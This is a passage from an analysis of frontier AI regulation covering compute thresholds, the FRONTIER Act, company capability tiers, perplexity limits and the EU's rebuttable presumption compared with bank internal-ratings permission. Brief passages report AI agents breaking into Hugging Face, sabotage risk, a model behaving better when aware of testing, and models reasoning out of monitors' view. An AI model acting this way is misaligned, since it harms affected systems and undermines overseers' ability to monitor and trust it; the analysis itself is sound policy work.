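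There is a reasonable case for leaving the threshold to legislators, because it determines who is subject to the law, and a company planning a training run a year ahead needs to know that an official won't change it halfway through. But a legislature may take a year or more to act, and the number of models above the threshold could change a lot by then. Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027, up from a handful in 2026, and over 200 by 2030.

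### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would set national rules and create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department to administer them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. The bill was still pending in the autumn and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

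The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) starts from the same 10^26 line as the states and then sorts developers by size, measured over the previous 36 months:

- Every developer above the compute line publishes a report when it releases a model, and tells the government about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, also publishes a safety framework, registers with the government and hires a yearly auditor to check that it follows the framework.
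- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also hires a government-licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. That organisation reports to the government at least every six months.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have the least freedom to rely on their own judgement, unlike in banking, where large banks are the most likely to have permission to use their own models. A smaller company's auditor would check only whether the company had followed its framework, though the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for what a framework contains.

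The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to choose thresholds that cover the developers whose activities pose catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. If better algorithms made models dangerous at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, meeting that requirement would take a lower threshold, and Congress would have to pass another law to set it.

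The compute threshold also limits the government's emergency power. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days. The bill defines a frontier model by compute, so the Secretary couldn't use this power against a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however strong the evidence that it was dangerous. A conclusive threshold is defensible for paperwork, where mistakes do little harm, but much harder to defend for an emergency order. By then the government has evidence about the model itself and no longer needs compute as a rough substitute.

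The summary also says the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and names the three state laws as the bill's target. Congress would then set the scope of these duties for the whole country.

### Five invented developers

The effect of combining compute with company size is easiest to see in examples. Assume that each of these developers offers its model to the public in Europe and the United States:

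| Developer | Training compute | Revenue | AI spending over three years | State laws | FRONTIER Act | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established lab | 4 × 10^26 | $8 billion a year | $15 billion | Heavier duties | Very large | Presumed systemic risk |
| Start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $30 million a year | $2 billion | Basic duties | Large | Presumed systemic risk |
| Lab that gives its models away | 3 × 10^26 | None | $12 billion | Basic duties | Lowest tier | Presumed systemic risk |
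| Software company | 1.2 × 10^26 | $2 billion a year | $400 million | Heavier duties | Lowest tier | Presumed systemic risk |
| Small firm | 5 × 10^25 | $20 million a year | $60 million | None | None | Presumed systemic risk |

The start-up shows why the FRONTIER Act's sponsors added a spending test. It is building very powerful models with investors' money, but the state laws treat it as small because it still has few customers. The federal revenue test is only $50 million over three years, or about $17 million a year, so the start-up easily meets it.

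The bill's top tier covers only developers that meet both a $10 billion spending test and a revenue test. A lab that spends more than $10 billion but gives its models away and has no revenue would therefore have no duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for developers that spend above some amount.

The software company would have fewer duties if the bill passed. State laws now require it to follow a published framework. Its AI spending is too low for the federal large tier, and states could no longer impose the missing duties themselves.

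### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Debate since then has mainly concerned what the government could do about a dangerous model. To have a model blocked, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court and prove a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

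*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and the risks of automated AI research, but criticises it as rigid. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the draft would override the state laws, so stronger rules would need another act of Congress. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. The draft has no legal force, and its text may change a good deal before a vote.

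### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law cover certain large AI companies and their activities as a whole, using a trigger such as spending on AI research and development instead of compute. The FRONTIER Act moves partway towards this approach.

One argument for company-level rules is that rules about individual models are poorly suited to some risks. Poor security can expose every model a company has, and a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. A company may also change a model every few weeks, and each version raises the question of whether it is a new model and which compute counts towards it. A company-level rule avoids most of these problems.

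Spending is also easier to check than compute because companies already keep audited accounts, but it still needs a careful definition. Ball's draft statute counts spending, measured under standard accounting rules, that is predominantly for frontier AI research and development. This includes data, staff and contractors but not general overhead. The draft treats two companies as affiliates once one owns 25% of the other's voting interests, which makes it harder to hide spending in a subsidiary. A large technology company would still have some freedom to decide which engineers work "predominantly" on frontier AI.

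The other attraction of thresholds is that they exempt small companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends the bill's spending test for this reason in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

One objection to compute thresholds is that a small firm can build a dangerous model. California's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. *Beyond Training* describes several ways to reach dangerous capabilities, including fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models and using more compute when the model runs. In its example, a capability that would normally take 10^26 FLOP of training might need only 10^24 if the model makes many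 attempts at each task. At late-2026 prices, the chips for 10^24 FLOP would cost about $300,000.

That example is less alarming than the price makes it seem, because the cost shifts to the user, who has to pay for thousands of attempts to get each answer. This would limit casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop a well-funded attacker who needs only a few good answers.

The objection also applies to compute thresholds. The small firm in the table uses too little compute to be covered by the American laws, whatever its revenue. The FRONTIER Act imposes its heavier duties only on companies above both thresholds, so a company below either one avoids them. A company that spent $20 billion on AI but kept each model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP would have no duties under the bill at all. A law that applied to developers above *either* threshold would cover both that company and the lab with no revenue, but it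 would also cover more harmless models.

Company size probably indicates who will develop a dangerous capability first, since the first version usually costs the most, but it is a poor guide to who will have the capability two years later, when cheaper methods have spread. A regulator that covers only large companies may therefore get early warning of a dangerous capability but have no authority over the small firms that reproduce it. The European Commission can address this by designating a model below the threshold, but none of the three state laws provides an equivalent power.

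In a two-track system, it makes sense for the company to hold the permission. A bank supervisor approves a bank's rating system and then lets the bank apply it to thousands of loans. An AI regulator could likewise approve a developer's method for assessing models once and review it regularly, while compute or capability still determined each model's default duties.

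## Capability tiers and who assigns them

Legislators use compute and revenue to guess which models might be dangerous. A model's capability tier depends on what it can do, and each tier has its own safeguards. To place a model in a tier, somebody has to test it or compare it with a model they have already tested.

### Tiers, inputs, risks and scores

Training compute has become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Algorithms had improved faster than outsiders assumed. If those figures include all the compute that the state laws count, these models aren't "frontier models" in California, New York or Illinois, though Anthropic is still a frontier developer if any of its models exceeded 10^26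 FLOP.

A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, for example to a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. The risk depends on the model's capability, but also on who can use it, how well its safeguards work and how it tends to behave. Anthropic (2026) reports on its transparency hub that in August it raised its estimate of the risk of models acting in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. It gave the same rating to Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, reasoning that a less capable model can still pose this kind of risk.

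Someone has to decide which benchmark results are dangerous. On Anthropic's index of general capability, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 167.93 and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 scores 169.12. Despite the similar scores, Anthropic applies stricter biology safeguards to Opus 5.5 because it judged Sonnet 5.5 much weaker at the work needed to develop a new weapon.

### The tiers that companies use

Companies define a tier by describing an ability that would be intolerably dangerous without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can test for this by having novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and comparing their success rates.

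These are the main tiers at Anthropic and OpenAI, with placements from August to October 2026:

| Developer | Tier | What a model in it could do | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons | Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | Help produce new chemical or biological weapons | None of these three |
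| Anthropic | Higher autonomy threshold | Do the work of large teams of top researchers, or dramatically speed it up | None of these three |
| OpenAI | High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | GPT-5.6 Sol, for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI | Critical | Open unprecedented new routes to severe harm | Astra, for cybersecurity, provisionally |

Anthropic applies two levels of safeguards within its CB-1 tier. Models in the tier get automated filters that detect and block requests for help with weapons. Opus 5.5 has broader filters, which also restrict some biology research with both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's older labels, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs), refer to packages of safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved its notes on ASLs to an appendix, though the company still describes Opus 5.5 as having ASL-3 protections.

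In April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* simplified an earlier set of levels to the two tiers in the table. The company assigns them separately for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. The High tier requires security controls in all three areas. For the first two, it also requires safeguards against misuse before public release, according to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The commentary also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to the Critical tier. OpenAI was still applying this version of the framework in August 2026, when it announced plans to revise it.

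Google DeepMind's equivalent is the "critical capability level". Its September 2025 framework sets these levels for misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, for harmful manipulation, and for automated AI research. When a model reaches one, the company reviews the case for the model's safety before releasing it.

All three companies define their own tiers, choose the tests and decide which tier each of their models belongs in. They can also change the tiers. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, the last of which revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's reason was sensible: the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. But a bank allowed to use its own risk models can't change the Basel formula, even for a good reason.

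### Placing a model before the evidence is in

A presumptive tier is the tier a rule assigns to a model until evidence justifies a different one. For instance, a regulator could treat every model above 10^26 FLOP as CB-1 from the first day of training. The developer would have to apply the CB-1 safeguards until it showed that the model belonged in a lower tier.

Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Its tests hadn't established that Opus 4 could significantly help a novice make a weapon, but Anthropic couldn't rule this out as it had for every earlier model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time, a model could keep the lighter ASL-2 safeguards only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so an unclear result meant stricter safeguards.

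OpenAI faced the same kind of doubt in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra, a model still in development. A model can reach that tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements and started monitoring everything the model did as an agent.

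Both companies acted on their own judgement after seeing test results. A presumptive tier would apply earlier, and the developer couldn't opt out by deciding it had no doubts.

When such caution turns out to be unnecessary, it delays training and uses extra compute for no benefit. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training and an indefinite hold on the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the inference compute it covered. Some of these measures were a response to a separate incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so they were not all due to Astra's provisional tier.

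Cases where a model's tier is unclear are likely to become more common. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so it did some of what the higher tier requires without placing the model there. If tests often fail to settle a model's tier, the tier will often depend on the rule for unclear results, which each developer currently writes for itself.

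Anthropic also used a shortcut when it reasoned that Sonnet 5.5 couldn't belong in a higher tier than Opus 5.5, because Sonnet was less capable on most tests. For Haiku 5.5, it relied on automated biology tests and skipped those with human experts and participants. A regulator could apply the Sonnet comparison in the other direction and presume that a new model belongs at least in the tier of the strongest model its developer has already placed, unless the developer shows that it is weaker. That rule would work without a compute figure, but it wouldn't cover a developer's first model.

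### Compute checkpoints

Early company frameworks also had automatic triggers, but these led to new tests, not safeguards. Anthropic used to reassess its models after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm halves the operations needed for a given result, a run of 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI set the trigger at a twofold increase in its first framework, from December 2023, and Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in its first, from May 2024.

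These checkpoints were appealingly simple, but developers had to estimate effective compute indirectly, for instance from how well a model predicted text. A clearly better model could also fall short of the trigger. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Anthropic's previous best model but didn't reach the fourfold increase. Anthropic's first policy also called for a sixfold safety margin, so that tests would give warning well before a model became dangerous. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that it couldn't confidently predict the margin with its methods.

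The current frameworks seem to have dropped these multiples. Since February 2026, Anthropic has assessed all its deployed models together in Risk Reports, with updates for individual models between reports. It promised to write sabotage reports for models "clearly exceeding" the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.5, a threshold based on capabilities rather than compute.

### Perplexity as a common yardstick

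If each company defines its own tiers, a regulator can't easily compare one company's CB-1 with another's High. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that all developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it.

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Suppose it gave the three tokens that came next in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, the typical probability per token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have given each of the three a probability of 1/2, for a perplexity of 2, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

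Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity and call it the loss. With natural logarithms, a perplexity of 4 is a loss of about 1.39, and a perplexity of 2 is a loss of about 0.69. Pretraining loss is the loss at the end of pretraining.

OpenAI published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. This drop is probably more significant than it sounds, because code is full of predictable tokens and most of the remaining uncertainty is presumably in the hard ones.

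Under the proposal, developers would adopt common limits on loss and other measurements. Each would commit not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone. A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for agreed limits on how smart AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

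Loss has several of the practical advantages of compute. It is a single number, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Unlike a FLOP count, it also reflects better algorithms, and it saturates more slowly than most benchmarks.

The limits would have to come soon to matter. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, had a loss of 0.761. If the faster pace continued, OpenAI's released models would reach the 0.68 to 0.70 range around April 2027, and its unreleased models would reach it sooner.

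Some of the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports this concern from the philosopher Toby Ord but doubts it, though he notes that OpenAI's text sample is small. He also points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect a per-token score.

### Anthropic's reply

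Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The main limitation is that pretraining loss doesn't measure what a model learns through reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the exchange, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability score is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

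| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet from 2024 and early 2025 all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan also thinks developers could easily manipulate loss. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining, or train partly on a different objective, and get a worse loss without hurting the finished model. Customers never see the loss, so the developer gives up almost nothing by making it worse. To lower its score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

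His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller base models with more reinforcement learning, which might be less safe. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and scored their misbehaviour in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. The scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2.

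Four models are weak evidence, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better because of the audit. There is also a risk that monitors will have less to read, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan acknowledges this but expects the monitoring models to improve too.

A shared limit would also require a common test. Anthropic's released models range from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, but these numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's because each company uses its own text and units. Somebody would have to assemble a common sample of text and keep it secret from every developer, since a model trained on the text would predict it too well.

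Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. The limits would depend on a capability index, on tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and on how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the numbers. An index also needs fixed rules. Opus 5.5 scores 169.12 on Anthropic's transparency hub and 177.4 in the figures that 凤凰网 took from Kaplan's article, for which Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configuration. That gap of about eight points is larger than the 6.9-point gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's strongest internal model.

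The disagreement is smaller than it looks for presumptive tiers. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability, so a low loss is a good reason to presume that a model belongs in a high tier. Reinforcement learning may have added a great deal of capability since the loss was measured, so a high loss isn't a good reason to move the model down. A regulator could use loss to assign models to tiers and require tests of the finished model before lowering its tier. Developers would still have an incentive to report a worse loss, so the regulator would probably also want a compute trigger.

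### A biology specialist

Suppose a laboratory uses 10^24 FLOP to train a model mostly on genetic data. The model designs viruses better than any public model, but it can't write a usable program. Its compute is below the EU and state thresholds, its general capability score would be low, and its perplexity on OpenAI's sample of code would be high. The state laws would exclude it anyway, because they cover only general-purpose models.

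Separate tiers for each area work better than a single ranking when a model's abilities are uneven. A model that is strong in biology but weak in cybersecurity would be in a high tier for biology and a low one for cybersecurity, so the laboratory would restrict access to its biology capabilities without paying for safeguards against hacking. Haiku 5.5 is a milder case, since it scores well below Opus 5.5 on general capability but both are in CB-1.

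The order of the biology tiers causes more trouble. CB-1 covers help for people with little training, while CB-2 covers new weapons, which take rare expertise. A specialist model that only a trained virologist could operate might fall short of CB-1 and still come close to CB-2. A rule that tested for CB-1 first and stopped if the model fell short would miss that risk, so a developer would have to test for each tier separately.

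Narrow test results can also overstate a model's capability. On part of one test, Haiku 5.5 predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than two larger Claude models, but it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences. One high score in biology shouldn't be enough to place a model in a high tier permanently.

A default tier can still cover specialized models if it has a separate compute threshold for them. President Biden's revoked executive order required reports on models trained mainly on biological sequence data above 10^23 operations, a thousandth of its general threshold. The hypothetical model's training compute would have been ten times the biological threshold.

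### The same model with different tools

A model in a chat window might explain a software flaw but have no way to exploit it. If a user lets a hundred copies of the same model run code and search the internet overnight, they might break into a company's network. OpenAI's Critical tier depends on what a model can do without human intervention, which depends partly on its tools.

OpenAI's August rules based safeguards partly on a model's access to tools. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, they required monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, they extended monitoring to every use with tools. This approach works inside a company that controls what its models can access. It works less well once customers connect a model to their own software, and a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what the model is connected to.

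A model's tier should reflect the strongest tools that users could plausibly attach, while the safeguards can vary by setting. A museum chatbot wouldn't need the monitoring that an autonomous coding agent needs, even if both run on the same model. The drawback is that a tier could become outdated without any change to the model if someone else releases a better tool for it.

Developers' tests don't always meet this standard. Anthropic found in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk that it had seriously underestimated its models was low. A developer trying to leave a presumptive tier would have a reason to omit such techniques, so the rule that assigns the tier would also have to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the amount of compute for the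 test.

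## Presumptions that a developer can rebut

A rule that assigns models to tiers will sometimes put a harmless model in a high tier. Lawyers call the rule a rebuttable presumption if the developer can contest the result with evidence. Whoever writes the rule has to decide who must prove what, how strong the proof must be, and which duties apply until the challenge is decided.

How strong the proof should be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a regulator thinks that excusing a dangerous model is nine times as bad as burdening a harmless one, and is 80% sure that a particular model is harmless. Excusing it has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, while keeping the duties has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the duties should stay. The two losses are equal at 90%, so the regulator should excuse only models that it is more than 90% sure are harmless. If both mistakes were equally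 bad, the threshold would be 50%.

Whether the duties apply while a challenge is pending determines who gains from delay. If filing suspends them, a developer with a weak case can file just to put them off for a few months. Keeping them in force avoids this, but a developer with a good case must then keep complying until the regulator decides.

### How the European procedure works

The closest existing case is the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for the systemic-risk class. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute therefore serves legally only as evidence of capability, and the developer can rebut the presumption with other evidence.

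In its notification to the European Commission, the developer must state the training compute to two significant figures and describe how it estimated that number. The developer submits any argument against the classification with the notification, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

The two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can pass before training starts, so a developer may have to argue about a model that doesn't exist yet. The Commission therefore accepts benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models as well as measured scores. It also "strongly" advises developers to include anything else that affects capability, such as the model's architecture, the size and preparation of its training data, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. It doesn't name particular benchmarks, set a passing score or require an outside tester.

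Most developers would presumably argue that their model isn't among the most advanced. The Act also lets them argue that a model is among the most advanced but still poses no systemic risk. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards, the obvious argument for this, because a model that needs them still poses a risk that somebody has to keep managing. For example, a laboratory whose model could help design a virus can't escape the systemic-risk classification by pointing to the model's filters.

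The required strength of proof is unclear. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that demonstrate the absence of systemic risk, while the Commission will ask whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. Calling a presumption into question is easier than disproving it, but "manifestly" makes the Commission's test stricter. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes the criteria as qualitative and as leaving the Commission wide discretion.

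The comparison also changes over time as newer models become "the most advanced models". Suppose a company notifies the Commission in December 2026 of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP that performs like good models from early 2025. The company has a strong case, because the model is barely over the threshold and well behind the leaders. It would have a weaker case for a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, even with the same forecast scores, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Anthropic trained some of its leading 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

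### While the Commission decides

Before rejecting a developer's arguments, the Commission has to send the developer a draft of its decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. The duties apply throughout this process. If the model crosses the threshold on 1 March and the Commission accepts the developer's arguments on 1 July, the developer has had to meet evaluation, incident reporting and security requirements for four months for a model that didn't need them. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer.

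The Commission can reverse an acceptance. The developer must notify it again if the original information turns out to have been incomplete or misleading, or if the facts change substantially, for instance because a long round of reinforcement learning has made the model much more capable.

Developers seem to have only one chance to contest the compute presumption. Under the Act, they submit their arguments with the notification, and the procedure for later reassessment covers only models that the Commission has designated individually. A model that was among the best in 2025 could therefore still be in the class in 2028, even if much better models are free to download by then.

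By early December 2026, there was no public report of a developer trying to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission had announced no decision on such an attempt. A developer could have tried without the public knowing, because filings go through a confidential platform, described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models. Outsiders could spot a successful rebuttal by comparing that list with known compute figures, but the list doesn't seem to be public yet.

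In its first formal requests for information, the AI Office asked additional questions of providers whose models are classified as posing systemic risk, Mätzler reports. A provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

### Models below the threshold

Below 10^25 FLOP, the burden of proof shifts from the developer to the Commission. The Commission can still designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts.

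Annex XIII of the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, contains seven criteria for the decision:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as an example;
- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
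- its reach in the EU market;
- the number of registered end users.

Under the criterion on market reach, the Commission presumes that a model's reach is high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This presumption doesn't settle the classification, because the Commission must weigh all seven criteria together.

A developer's duties for a designated model begin when the developer hears of the decision. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation, and it must wait another six months after each refusal. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold whose developer failed to notify it. In that case, the duties apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the developer may face a fine.

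Designation wouldn't necessarily cover the biology specialist described earlier, which took 10^24 FLOP to train and could design viruses but not write a program. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech. Its compute suggests that it is general-purpose, but it isn't, because its range of tasks is too narrow. A virus designer with an equally narrow range would presumably also be outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models, however dangerous it was.

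### How a bank earns permission

A bank applying to use the internal ratings-based approach (IRB) also bears the burden of proof, and it uses the standard risk weights until its supervisor approves the application. But the evidence it needs is quite different, as Better Regulation's *The Basel Framework* lists 148 paragraphs of minimum requirements for IRB, whereas the Commission's guidance on rebutting the compute presumption has ten.

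Much of the difference comes from the bank's history. The Basel Committee's minimum requirements say that a bank must have used a broadly compliant rating system for at least three years before it qualifies, so a new bank can't qualify however skilled its statisticians are. A bank also needs at least five years of data to estimate default probabilities, and at least seven if it wants to estimate losses on defaulted company loans.

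The bank must also validate its estimates by comparing them with actual defaults. Suppose it has 4,000 borrowers in a grade with an estimated default probability of 0.5%. It should see about 20 defaults in an average year and about 100 over five years. If 160 borrowers default over five years, the estimate may be too low, or the period may have included a recession. The bank needs written standards, set in advance, for how large a gap it will tolerate, and it must raise the estimate if defaults keep exceeding it. Staff who are independent of the lending business review the rating system, and so do auditors.

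The EU procedure does not require any of this history. A start-up could rebut the presumption for its first model, using forecasts from a method that nobody has checked.

| | EU rebuttal | IRB permission |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must show | One model isn't among the most advanced, or poses no systemic risk | Its rating system measures risk reliably |
| Track record | None | At least three years of use and five years of default data |
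| Rules while it waits | Systemic-risk duties | Standard risk weights |
| Result of success | The model leaves the class | The bank's estimates help set its capital requirement |
| Later checks | New notification if the facts change | Regular comparison with actual defaults |

The most important row in the table is the one showing what happens after a successful application. A developer that rebuts the presumption is released from all the systemic-risk duties and keeps only the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. By contrast, a bank with IRB permission remains fully regulated. Its estimates lower the capital requirement without removing it, and the supervisor keeps checking them.

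With an all-or-nothing exit, a model that is among the best at hacking stays in the class even if its developer proves that it is very poor at biology. Under a system closer to IRB, that proof would let the developer drop the biology safeguards and keep the others.

An all-or-nothing rebuttal also makes mistakes more serious. If a bank underestimates a risk by a fifth, it holds somewhat too little capital, but if the Commission wrongly accepts a rebuttal, all the systemic-risk duties disappear at once. The arithmetic in the 90% example implies that the Commission should demand stronger proof than it would for a partial reduction, so fewer developers will succeed.

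### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act, provides more graduated relief. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk.

The reference model must either have completed the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared. The developer must also know that model well enough to compare the new one with it. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must have no reason to foresee new ways it could cause the harm in question. If the new model qualifies, the developer can skip the independent outside evaluators that the Code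 otherwise requires for that risk, and the developer explains why in its report to the AI Office.

Suppose a company has put a large model through the full process and then trains a smaller version. The company can do without outside biology evaluators if the smaller model scores lower on every relevant biology benchmark, but it still needs outside cybersecurity evaluators if that model is slightly better at finding software flaws. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it placed Claude Sonnet 5.5 no higher than the more capable Opus 5.5.

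This is closer to IRB than the rebuttal procedure is. The model stays in the systemic-risk class, but the developer's own assessment reduces some of its duties, and the reduction can differ from one risk to another. However, the developer decides whether the model qualifies and tells the AI Office afterwards, whereas a bank can't use its estimates until a supervisor has approved the system that produces them.

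The relief is also sensibly limited. A model that is more capable than any its developer has assessed can't qualify, so the full obligations apply to the newest and least understood models. The exception for models that were on the market before the Code is a weakness, because nobody had to assess them under its rules, but they are now well behind the frontier, which limits the harm.

### The argument for two tracks

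The case for giving AI regulation a default track and an own-assessment track rests on four premises:

1. Default rules protect the public when the evidence about a model is poor.
2. Developers know more about their models than regulators do.
3. The prospect of permission gives developers a reason to share what they know.
4. Regulators can judge the evidence that developers give them.

If all four are true, a regulator should do better with both tracks than with either one alone. But if regulators can't judge the evidence, they will give permission to whichever developer argues best, and the default track alone would be safer.

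#### Defaults protect when evidence is poor

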